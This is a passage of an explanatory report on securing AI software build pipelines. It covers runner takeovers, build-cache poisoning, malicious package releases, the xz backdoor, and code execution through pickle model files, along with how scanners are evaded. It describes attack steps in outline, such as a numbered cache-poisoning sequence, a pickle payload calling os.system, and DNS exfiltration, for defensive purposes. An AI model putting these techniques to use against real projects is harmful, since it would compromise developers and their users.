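SolarWinds later redesigned its build system around short-lived environments that are automatically destroyed after completing a specific job. The attackers' scheduled task would have disappeared with the first machine. The new design still might not have stopped them, because they had spent months in the company's development environment and could have tried to alter the image or the control plane instead. SLSA Level 3 has the same limit, since it does not cover a compromise of the build platform. Even so, a company can guard one image and one control plane more closely than a server where every build runs.

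### How two researchers took over PyTorch's runners

PyTorch tests proposed code changes automatically, and some of these tests run on self-hosted runners, which are machines that a project supplies and maintains itself. By default, a self-hosted runner takes one job after another, while each of GitHub's hosted runners serves only one. GitHub advises against connecting self-hosted runners to public repositories, because anyone can propose a change there, and testing the change means running its code.

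In the summer of 2023, Khan and another security researcher, John Stawinski, showed how serious this was for PyTorch. By default, GitHub required maintainers to approve automated jobs only from people who had never contributed. The researchers therefore fixed a typo in a document and became contributors when PyTorch accepted the fix. They then submitted a draft change whose test job installed a remote-control program on three of the project's runners. Security tools were unlikely to notice the program because it was GitHub's own runner software, connected to an account the researchers controlled.

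The researchers then waited for other people's jobs to arrive. Many jobs receive a temporary token for the repository and keep it in a file on the runner until they finish. The researchers copied a token with write permission. They used it to delete the logs of their own jobs and, as proof of access, to change the title of a published release.

A temporary token expires with its job, but the researchers used this one to start other automated jobs with an altered script. From those jobs they obtained longer-lasting credentials for more than 90 repositories and for the cloud storage that held PyTorch releases. At least one of the jobs ran on a new, clean GitHub-hosted runner, but its secrets were still exposed because the researchers had changed the job's instructions. In DevClass' *Spotlight on GitHub self-hosted runners again as researcher demonstrates attack on PyTorch*, Stawinski says the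 researchers could have uploaded malicious releases and potentially added code to PyTorch's main branch.

The researchers reported the problem in August 2023 to Meta, whose bug bounty programme covered PyTorch. Meta said in October that it considered the issue mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. They thought the easiest fix was to require approval for every outsider's jobs, and were unimpressed that PyTorch had chosen other controls instead.

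PyTorch's written policy does require approval for people outside the project. To keep the number of approvals manageable, however, the project readily gives regular contributors permission to write to the repository. Its stricter rules apply to releases:

- Each release build runs on a machine that the project rents for that build and gives back afterwards.
- Release builds start without any cached files.
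- The credentials for publishing to the main package indexes never go into the repository's store of secrets, so someone has to complete the last step by hand.
- The project does not publish program files on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write permission could overwrite them.

These rules would have blocked most of the researchers' routes to a release. PyTorch still reuses some runners for ordinary tests to make better use of its hardware, and acknowledges that an intruder on one of them could interfere with later jobs. For that reason, it does not rely on the repository's secret store. This seems a sensible compromise for a project with scarce GPUs, as long as nobody publishes what those runners produce.

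### How an attacker poisons a build cache

Fresh runners would have ended the researchers' remote control after one job. But they do not help when a new machine loads files stored by an earlier job, which is what a build cache is for. Hasan, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* that 266 of 952 repositories using GitHub's automation service had enabled caching at some point.

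To cache files on GitHub, a developer specifies a folder to store and a key that later jobs use to find it. The key often combines the name of the operating system with a fingerprint of the package list, so when the list changes, the job creates a new entry under a new key. The key identifies what the folder should contain but does not verify the actual contents. If an attacker stores altered packages under the right key, the next job that looks up that key will load them as usual.

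An attack typically goes like this:

1. An outsider proposes a code change or posts a comment, which starts an automated job.
2. A flaw in the job's definition lets the outsider's code run. The job may have no valuable credentials, but it can write to the cache that the main branch uses.
3. The code stores altered files under a key that a release job will later look up. The platform destroys the machine, but the cache entry remains.
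4. The release job starts on a fresh machine, restores the entry and runs the altered files. The attacker's code can now change the release or steal the publishing credentials.

A shared cache is vulnerable when a job that outsiders can influence can write what a trusted job later reads. GitHub restricted this in June 2026, a month after the compromise of TanStack, a group of web development libraries that Hive Security lists among the victims of cache poisoning. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a job outsiders can trigger can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. If the job tries to save something, it logs a warning and continues. Ordinary tests of proposed changes can still write, but only to a separate part of the cache.

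Jobs that start on a schedule or when a developer adds code to the repository keep full access to the shared cache. In the email company's case, the malicious package arrives through the company's own package list, so a job that GitHub trusts installs it, and the package can still poison the cache. It would help if the company used GitHub's setting for limiting each job's cache access separately. A simpler protection is to turn off caching in every job that produces or publishes a release, as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, recommends in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*.

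### The Ultralytics releases of December 2024

An attacker compromised Ultralytics, an AI library for analysing images, when it had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. The attacker exploited a known type of flaw in the project's automated jobs, which treated text from a proposed change as a command. The malicious releases came out by two routes.

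The first route went through the build cache. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), Ultralytics version 8.3.41 appeared on 4 December 2024 and remained available for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42, released three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed, was also malicious because taking down the first release had not removed the cause.

*Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from the staff of PyPI, the public index that distributed the library, explains how investigators narrowed down the source of the malicious code. Signed build records showed that the first releases had come through the project's normal automated process, not from someone uploading files with a token. This meant the code was either in the repository or added during the build, and further investigation led to the cache.

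On 7 December the attacker bypassed the project's build process and uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI, using a token that the automated jobs could still access and that nobody had revoked. These releases had no build records, and nothing in the source repository corresponded to them. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project switched to short-lived credentials.

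A release job that did not use the cache would have blocked the first route. But once the attacker had the token, no change to the build environment could have prevented the second pair of releases. PyPI advises publishers to avoid shared caches when they build and release software, and to replace all long-lived credentials after a compromise, since the attacker has probably copied them.

### How many later builds one hostile job can reach

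The starting state matters because many builds can run before anyone discovers a hostile job. If a company runs 40 builds a day and takes three days to discover that one job was hostile, another 120 builds will have run by then.

| Set-up | Share of later builds exposed | Builds exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, reused for every build | All | 120 |
| Fresh machines, with a poisoned cache entry that a quarter of builds restore | One quarter | 30 |
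| Fresh machines and no shared cache | None | 0 |

An "exposed" build is one the attacker could alter, whether or not they do. The count excludes the hostile job's own output, which is unsafe in every case. The figures depend on five assumptions: the attacker keeps control of the reused machine, the poisoned entry stays in the cache for all three days, discovery ends the exposure at once, the boundary around each build holds, and no build uses another's output.

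These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the company spreads its jobs evenly over ten reused machines and the attacker controls only one, 12 later builds are exposed instead of 120. If builds that restore the poisoned entry then store altered files under other keys, more than 30 builds may be exposed. The count also gives every build equal weight, although one exposed release can do more harm than a hundred exposed tests.

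The most important assumption is that the hostile code runs only once. If a malicious package stays on the company's list, all 120 builds may install it again, each on its own clean machine, and the three set-ups do equally badly. Ephemeral environments prevent an attack from carrying over between builds, but not from returning with the inputs.

### Isolation and escape in a formal model

The calculation assumes that boundaries hold and that builds do not feed one another. Both assumptions can be examined more systematically. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) extends MulVal, a program that works out how an attacker could move through a computer network. The user lists facts, such as which builds run on which host and which software has known flaws, and the program applies fixed rules to find the paths that lead to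 a compromise.

The paper represents builds without isolation as several build processes in one environment, separated only by file permissions. If malicious code there can write to a tool that another process uses, the program treats that process and everything it produces as compromised. In isolated builds, each process has its own environment, so the compromise can't spread between processes this way.

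The model assumes isolation works unless the user lists a flaw that allows escape. An escape requires both malicious code running in the environment and such a flaw in software inside the environment or on its host. Another rule treats every environment on a compromised host as compromised.

Even perfect isolation doesn't stop malicious code from passing between builds when one uses an artifact from another. At the email company, a compromised training job can affect the conversion job and then the packaging job, even though each starts on a clean machine. A poisoned cache entry works the same way, because one build produces it and another uses it as input.

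Soeiro and colleagues also found that the analysis took 53 seconds for 3,000 hosts and 39,000 software artifacts, but 4 hours and 46 minutes for 15,000 hosts and 195,000 artifacts. Computing time would therefore be no obstacle for a small company. Keeping an accurate list of everything in each build would be harder. The program cannot find a path through something the user has left out, and it does not estimate how likely an attack is.

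### What clean starts cost AI developers

Starting each build from nothing takes time. PyTorch says its release builds are much slower than test builds that reuse earlier work, and it accepts the delay only for releases. Some of its tests also need specialised GPU machines, which are too scarce to leave idle while the platform prepares a fresh environment.

AI builds also tend to need large files. Suppose, as an invented but realistic example, that each of the 40 daily builds downloads a 10 GB container image and 14 GB of model weights, for a total of 960 GB a day. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, each build waits a little over three minutes, or about two hours a day across all builds. A three-minute wait is tolerable for a release but annoying for a developer testing a one-line change.

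The company can avoid most of this delay by keeping a local copy of the files and giving builds read-only access to it. This works well for published weights because they don't change, so the company can record their fingerprint once and check it before each use. A folder of installed packages from last night's build is harder to check because nobody knew in advance exactly what it should contain.

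Teams that cannot use a fresh machine for every build can at least reserve one for building. Hugging Face's *Security* recommends this to developers of GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU and are unrelated to operating system kernels. It advises running only sandboxed builds on the dedicated machine, on the grounds that attackers are less likely to compromise a specialised machine. This keeps email, web browsing and everyday development work off the machine, but one build can still affect the next.

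Training is the hardest case because a run can take weeks. An environment that the platform creates for a three-week run and destroys at the end is ephemeral by definition, but an intruder who gets in on the first day still has three weeks to work. The company could limit this by moving the run to a fresh machine every night and resuming it from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and other training state. Long runs need checkpoints anyway, because a hardware failure would otherwise destroy weeks of work.

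Restarting a small model every night can be quick. Loading a 100 GB checkpoint at ten gigabits per second takes 80 seconds. Restarting a run across thousands of GPUs wastes far more GPU time, because they all sit idle until the last one is ready.

A restart removes background processes and altered tools, but the checkpoint passes from the old machine to the new one. An intruder can change the weights in it or, if the file format allows code, add a program that runs when the next machine loads it. The company should store checkpoints outside the training environment and keep other jobs from writing to them. The training job should be able to add new checkpoints but not overwrite or delete old ones. If the company discovers an intrusion that began on day ten, it can go back to the checkpoint from day nine and lose only part of the run.

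## Controlling what enters a build: dependencies and network access

Installing even one malicious package can compromise a fresh machine. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing in advance which files a build may use and restricting which computers it may contact.

### What happens when a build installs a package

The email company's runner installs Python packages with pip, the standard installer. For each name on the company's list, pip looks up the available versions in an index, normally PyPI, and picks the newest one the list allows. It then repeats the search for each of that package's dependencies. Most of the company's several hundred packages are these indirect, or transitive, dependencies.

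Next, pip downloads a file for each package. Some files are wheels, which pip only has to unpack, and others are source distributions, which pip must build first. To build one, according to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the tools the package asks for and runs the package's own build code. Those tools are packages too, so one installation can start another round of downloads. The temporary environment, which the documentation calls "isolated", is only a directory that keeps the build tools from clashing with the user's packages. The build code can still read the user's files and use the network.

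### Where hostile code first runs

Malicious code in a source distribution can run before anyone uses the package. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), an analysis of 370 Python packages, counted 155 instances of code that ran at installation and 25 of code that ran on import, when another program loads the package. Embrace The Red's *Malicious Python Packages and Code Execution via pip download* shows that pip's download command can also run code from a source archive, even though it installs nothing.

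A wheel has no build code to run, but it can include a .pth file, and Python executes certain lines in those files every time it starts. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that one used a .pth file, so it ran even if no program imported LiteLLM, while the other ran only when a program loaded a particular part of the library. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes a stealthier option, in which the attacker hides the code in a function that a program may not call until the finished product is on a customer's computer.

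### The torchtriton attack of December 2022

An attacker can also get a build to install the wrong package. In 2022, PyTorch's daily test versions, called nightlies, depended on a package named torchtriton. PyTorch kept this package on its own index, and nobody had registered the name on PyPI until an attacker claimed it and uploaded a malicious package.

PyTorch (2022) reports that people who installed the Linux nightly with pip between 25 and 30 December got an attacker's package because PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's index. More exactly, pip compares the versions on all the indexes it is configured to search and normally installs the highest, so an attacker can get a package installed by giving it a large version number.

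The malicious program ran when someone imported the package. It collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS is the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. PyTorch replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could claim it. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

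### Fixing exact versions by hash

The email company could have avoided torchtriton with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, and a hash, or fingerprint, of each file. If pip receives a different file, the hash does not match and the installation stops. Pip's *Secure installs* describes a hash-checking mode that also rejects any package without a listed hash. The company has to store the hashes itself, because an attacker who can replace a file on the index may be able to replace the hash there too.

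A version number alone does not determine which files a build might download. One release can contain several files for different systems, and publishers on PyPI used to be able to add more years later. Someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version. PyPI closed this route in July 2026, before anyone was known to have used it, by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

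A lock file stops a file from changing after the company has locked it. It doesn't help if the file was already malicious, and it preserves old flaws. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) cites a study of JavaScript projects in which pinning versions led to more security vulnerabilities because dependencies went out of date. Such flaws are common in AI projects. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that about three-quarters of the open-source language models it examined listed at least one vulnerable dependency. A company that pins versions therefore still needs a routine for updating them.

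The LiteLLM attack gave a rough measure of how many AI developers pin their dependencies. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM usually has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 230,000 to 300,000 in that time. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were unpinned and took the latest version. FutureSearch counts about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, which by the same method gives 50 to 70 per cent. Both estimates assume a steady rate of installation, and a single automated system can account for thousands of installations.

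FutureSearch also looked at the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 88 per cent allowed the malicious versions and 9 per cent required one exact safe version. The first figure overstates the risk, because many of these packages are libraries, which usually accept a range of versions so that they can work alongside other libraries. An application that uses them can still have its own lock file.

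### Internal mirrors

A mirror is a server that keeps copies of packages for the company's builds. If builds can use only the mirror, and the mirror never looks on PyPI for names the company uses internally, an outsider cannot take over one of those names as the torchtriton attacker did. A mirror also keeps builds working when a publisher withdraws a package, a risk that SLSA's other protections do not address.

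The protection a mirror gives depends largely on how packages get into it. Many mirrors fetch whatever a build requests and keep a copy, so they pass on a new malicious release just as PyPI does. Attackers also target mirrors themselves. SLSA cites a researcher who ran public mirrors of several popular package registries and could have used them to distribute malicious packages. The company should keep checking hashes even when the files come from its own server.

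### Waiting before accepting new releases

Most malicious releases don't last long. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in 2025, examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. A build that ignores releases younger than seven days would have avoided those eight. Pip has supported such a rule since version 26.1, released in April 2026.

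*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. By the end of April 2026, only 135 of them had set a waiting period for updates, most often seven days. Dependabot has since made three days the default, so many more projects now wait without having chosen to.

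Waiting also delays fixes. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates, and PyPI advises developers to scan for known vulnerabilities so that they know when to override the rule. Tools also don't always measure a release's age correctly. For the reusable components of GitHub's automated jobs, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code change, so a component written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day rule.

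Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting works only because other people install the malware first. The objection has some merit, since FutureSearch says the LiteLLM malware was noticed because a bug kept starting new copies of it on victims' machines. But detection does not have to depend on victims. Security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI, and reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine in another attack that spring. If everyone waited a week, researchers would still have that week to scan. Waiting would not protect against malware that nobody has yet learned to recognise, because the scans would miss it.

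### Turning off install scripts

On 31 March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *npm's defaults are bad* that the malware ran from a new package the attacker had made axios depend on, not from axios's own code. The attacker had uploaded a harmless version of this package eighteen hours earlier, then a malicious one. npm, the usual JavaScript package manager, automatically ran the malicious version's install script.

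GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless a project approves them, and by default no longer fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could make npm run a program chosen by the dependency's author, even when the user had told npm to ignore scripts.

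The nearest equivalent in pip is to refuse source distributions and accept only wheels. Both measures block code that runs during installation, including the axios attacker's script. They don't stop code that runs from a .pth file or on import, as torchtriton's did. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes a more recent case, the 2026 compromise of the lightning package, whose malicious code also ran on import. A training job imports its packages seconds after installing them, so blocking install scripts may gain very little time.

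### Fetching first and building offline

A stronger arrangement uses a fetch stage to download and check everything the build needs, then a build stage that runs with no network connection. Malicious code in the build stage cannot download more malware or send the customers' emails anywhere.

Red Hat uses Fromager, an open-source tool, to build AI packages from source. According to Red Hat's *Build more secure optimized AI supply chains* (2026), Fromager's first mode finds the full set of dependencies and records the order in which to build them. A second mode repeats the same build from that record. During compilation, Fromager uses a Linux network namespace to block all connections except those within the machine.

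The fetch stage also needs to be confined, since downloading a source package can run the package's code. The email company should run this stage in a microVM that holds no credentials or customer data, and pass on only files whose hashes match those in the lock file.

An offline build can still contain code of unknown origin. While preparing images for AI notebooks, Red Hat (2026) was tempted to fetch prebuilt programs for tools that were awkward to compile. This would have satisfied the rule against network access, but Red Hat would not have built those programs or known exactly what was in them. The company decided to compile from source or use approved packages instead. An offline build also does not prevent hostile code from altering the artifact, which may then contact the attacker from a customer's network.

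### Limiting outgoing connections

Some jobs can't run offline. A long training run, for example, may have to save checkpoints to remote storage and report its progress. For such jobs, the company can use an allow-list, which blocks every outgoing connection except those to named destinations.

GitHub's hosted runners had no such limit in March 2026, when GitHub (2026) announced plans for a firewall. It aimed to offer a preview within nine months. The firewall would run outside the virtual machine, so an attacker with root access inside the machine could not switch it off. Customers could first record which connections their jobs make, then block all others.

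An allow-list stops malware from sending data straight to the attacker's server. It doesn't help if a permitted destination accepts uploads from anyone, as code repositories and model-sharing sites do. The attacker can then use an account there to collect the data.

Malware can also leak secrets through DNS, which is easier to overlook. The torchtriton malware sent its DNS queries to a particular outside server, so a strict allow-list would have blocked them. But malware can also use the company's own DNS server to look up a name such as "secret.attacker.example". That server passes the query on to the attacker's server, which reads the secret from the name. A name can have about 250 characters, so a stolen token fits into a few queries. The company therefore has to restrict which names a build can look up as well as which addresses it can reach.

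### How Nix and Bazel enforce declared inputs

The build tools Nix and Bazel combine these precautions to make builds hermetic. In Nix, each package has a recipe that lists its source code, compiler, libraries and scripts. Nix runs the recipe in a sandbox that contains only those inputs and has no network access. If the build script looks for a library that the recipe doesn't list, the build usually fails. Downloads have their own recipes, which may use the network but must state the expected hash of the result. Nix rejects any file that doesn't match.

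Bazel divides a build into steps, each with its own list of inputs. It downloads outside files beforehand, checks them against any hashes the developers have supplied, and runs each step in a directory that contains the declared inputs. Its default sandbox on Linux is looser than Nix's, because steps can use the network and read the host's system files. A team that wants hermetic builds has to restrict both.

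Smaller build steps make rebuilding faster. *Nix* (2026) notes that reusing earlier results can speed up builds by up to a hundredfold, but that Nix reuses only whole packages, whereas Bazel can reuse the unchanged parts of a package. This matters for a library as large as PyTorch, which can take hours to compile. But *Vibenix* (2026) cites research by Alfadel and McIntosh, who found organisations abandoning Bazel because it was hard to learn and developers had to keep describing dependencies in fine detail by hand.

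### Why AI projects are hard to build this way

GPU software is the first obstacle. NVIDIA supplies much of it only in compiled form, so a developer can pin its hash but can't build it from source. The GPU driver belongs to the host, so a build or test that uses it depends on something outside the declared inputs. Versions also have to match closely. daily.dev's *pip install vllm* summarises a case in which a build of xFormers, a library that speeds up certain models, silently left out the code for AMD's GPUs because an environment variable was missing. The build appeared to succeed, but the software crashed weeks later on the target hardware.

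Many AI packages also contain extensions written in C++ or similar languages. Devasthale (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, points out that pip and similar tools quietly download prebuilt binaries even when a developer is trying to build everything from source. In the email company's case, a lock file would guarantee that every build gets the same binary, but it would not show what source code the binary came from.

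Many AI libraries download weights the first time a program loads a model by name, and they use the current revision unless the developer specifies an exact one. This download fails in a hermetic build. The company can prevent this by declaring the base model and dataset as inputs, each with a hash, and fetching them before the build.

A list of files doesn't show which ones belong together. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the exact model it was trained on. No package manager checks that the two match. If a company uses a model hosted by another firm to label its training emails, it can't pin that model, because the provider may change it at any time.

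Some AI coding agents, which write and run code for developers, are also set up to fetch the latest version of a package. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined public configurations for such agents. Among the configurations that used MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, 24.5 per cent included at least one package with no fixed version. No comparable figure is readily available for how many AI projects build hermetically.

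### The xz backdoor

These controls all check where a file came from or limit what it can do during the build, but they can't establish whether its source code is malicious. The attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, showed this in 2024. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, won the maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish releases.

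Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, which Jia Tan released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. The attacker disguised its compiled code as test data for the compression tools. A script that was in the release archive but not in the public repository extracted this code during the build and inserted it into the xz library. On some Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads that library, so the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

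A hermetic build would have compiled the compromised archive unchanged. The archive was the project's official release, so its hash would have matched. It contained everything the attack needed, so cutting off the network would have made no difference. Building from the repository instead would have left out the script that triggered the attack, but a maintainer could have put the script there too, though someone would have been more likely to notice it.

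A seven-day wait before adopting new versions would also have failed to stop the xz backdoor, because the first malicious version was public for about five weeks before anyone discovered it. Linux distributions review new versions before they pass them on, yet the backdoor reached the development versions of Debian and Fedora, though not their stable releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. Willison summarises a survey by Filippo Valsorda of 18 open-source compromises from 2024 and 2025, three of which began, like the xz attack, when a maintainer gave access to someone who later proved untrustworthy.

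## Handling untrusted datasets and model files

The email company's build also uses a model and a dataset. The company can pin both by hash, as it does its packages, so that every build gets the same files. But a hash does not make a file safe to open, and some model files contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them.

### How opening a pickle file runs code

To save a model, a program has to turn objects in memory into a sequence of bytes. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, and PyTorch relies on it. A typical PyTorch file is a ZIP archive that contains the raw weights and a pickle describing how to put them together.

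A pickle is a list of instructions for a very simple machine inside Python. The machine keeps a stack, or pile of items, and each instruction adds items to the top or takes them off. Most instructions build ordinary values such as numbers and lists. A few can fetch any function Python is able to import, and others can call it. This harmless pickle does both:

1. GLOBAL finds Python's print function and puts it on the stack.
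2. BINUNICODE puts the text "hello" on top of it.
3. TUPLE1 wraps the text as the function's arguments.
4. REDUCE takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.
5. STOP ends the list and returns whatever is on top of the stack.

Any program that loads this file displays "hello". An attacker would replace "hello" with an operating system command and the print function with os.system, which runs that command. The attacker can put these instructions inside a working model, so the victim still gets the weights and may notice nothing.

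Python lets pickle call functions when it loads a file because complicated objects need them to be rebuilt. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which names a function and arguments for rebuilding an object. For example, a class for arrays of weights might name a function that reads them from another file. Pickle records the function's name when saving the object and calls that function when loading the object, whatever the function does.

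Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, but it is still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45 per cent contained a pickle model, and 21 per cent contained only pickle models.

### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each tensor (an array of numbers) with its name, shape, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers. A program that loads the file reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function.

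The program that reads the header can still have bugs. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten problems, none of high severity. The most notable was that the library didn't check whether a file ended where its last tensor did. An attacker could append a second model in another format, so that one program would load a harmless model from the file and another program would load a backdoored one. The library now rejects files with extra data.

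The auditors also found that a header could list the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, but some other programs accepted them and could keep different entries. The email company should therefore check a model with the same library its builds use.

Some formats that don't use pickle still store the model's computation as well as its weights. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for example, contains a graph of operations, and some legitimate operations can read files or open network connections. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four published attacks built from such operations. Of the four scanners they tried, two could not read the format, and the other two raised the same alarms for harmless models as for the attacks.

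### Code that comes with a model or dataset

A safetensors file holds a model's weights but not the code that computes with them, so the program that loads the file must supply that code. For a new type of model, the code often comes from the same repository as the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. Some datasets also come with a loading script that downloads and arranges the records. Model code and loading scripts are ordinary programs, and converting the weights or data to a safe format doesn't make them safer.

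In May 2026 an attacker published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model under a similar name on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) explains that the copy's description was almost identical to the original's but told users to run a script. The script displayed fake training output, fetched a command from a public web page and, on Windows, ran it. The command installed malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

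The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security tools for AI, thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated the download count. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had usernames that fit one of two auto-generated patterns.

HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account. Five of the repositories had names indicating GGUF, a format that stores weights without pickle. Choosing a safe format would not have protected anyone who ran the script, but an offline environment would have, because the script had to fetch its command from the internet.

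### Why weights-only loading did not solve the problem

PyTorch's main protection against malicious pickles is weights-only loading, which lets a pickle use only functions on a short approved list. A file that references os.system fails to load. Weights-only loading has been on by default since version 2.6.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a crafted model could run an attacker's commands even with weights-only loading turned on. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. The original report, in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation described this way of loading as safe. Users of the affected versions had to turn on weights-only loading themselves, so the flaw affected people who had deliberately taken this precaution.

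PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.6.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second one, in which a malicious file could corrupt memory during weights-only loading and possibly run code. The record listed no known attacks in January 2026, and PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, so a team that installs those packages may have the flaw without realising it.

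Some models also need functions that are not on the approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4 per cent contained at least one model that weights-only loading would reject. Some libraries disable weights-only loading to keep such models working, so their users may not know that it is off.

Kellas and colleagues built a tool that analyses a library's source code and creates an approved list for that library's models. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also rejected about a fifth of 252 harmless ones. A separate list for each library is more useful than one general list, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the rejected models.

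An approved list also works only if the functions on it are genuine. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an attack that replaces an approved part of Python's standard library with a version that can run any code. Weights-only loading then accepted 961 of 1,000 malicious models. However, the victim first has to install the attacker's package, which could do its damage without a model. The attack therefore adds little risk for a company that already controls its packages.

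### How often scanners miss malicious models

Most scanners check a pickle's instructions against a list of dangerous functions without running the pickle. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested four scanners, including two used on Hugging Face, in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. They took an easily recognised attack, a call to os.system, and packed it in 22 ways that AI libraries could still load, such as by compressing the pickle or putting one archive inside another. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22.

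Liu and colleagues also found 133 functions that attackers could use instead of the well-known dangerous ones. The best scanner missed 89 per cent of them. In a third test, the researchers tried nine ways of writing files that trigger errors in scanners, and seven got past all four scanners. A company should therefore reject any file that makes its scanner crash.

Some suppliers responded by improving their tools. When Ali and Case tested newer versions and other scanners in 2026, the best two recognised 14 and all 15 of the 15 substitute functions. But none of the four scanners they tested could find an attack inside a compressed Joblib file. Joblib is a library that many Python programs use to save models.

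The table combines results from Ali and Case with a test by Pradhan and colleagues.

| Scanner | Found among 41 malicious models on Hugging Face | Found among 3,000 models built to evade scanners | False alarms among 252 harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 0 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 0 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 3,000 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | Not tested | 91 |

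Fickling's perfect score in the second test means little, because Fickling also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless models that Pradhan and colleagues gave it. That test was unusually hard, since the researchers designed the malicious models to avoid detection.

The 41 malicious models are better evidence of what attackers upload. Ali and Case found them among 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms over six weeks in spring 2026. They used their own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors its system calls. The percentages therefore show what share of ModelShield's discoveries the other scanners caught, not what share of all malicious models.

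To look for models that ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, only eight of which were malicious. ModelShield had found five of those eight. Someone relying on the scanners would have had to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models in the table, but it detected only 47 of 84 malicious ones in the same collection. The 37 misses are less serious than they look, because 23 of those models did nothing harmful when run, and most of the 23 only printed a message. Others needed Windows or a package the test machine lacked.

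Running a model to test it can also miss malware, which may wait for a particular input or date, or stay inactive if it detects a test environment. The malware in the fake Privacy Filter repository checked for signs of a virtual machine. Just loading the model is not enough either, because 19 of the 41 malicious models acted only when a program used them.

Simple checks, such as looking at file size, can still catch careless attackers. One of the 41 models gave its author remote control of the victim's machine and had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield detected it. The file was presented as a language model that should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but it was only 10 KB.

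### How researchers hijacked a conversion service

Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and the service loaded the model, saved it in the new format and proposed adding the result to the repository. The proposal came from an official account called SFconvertbot.

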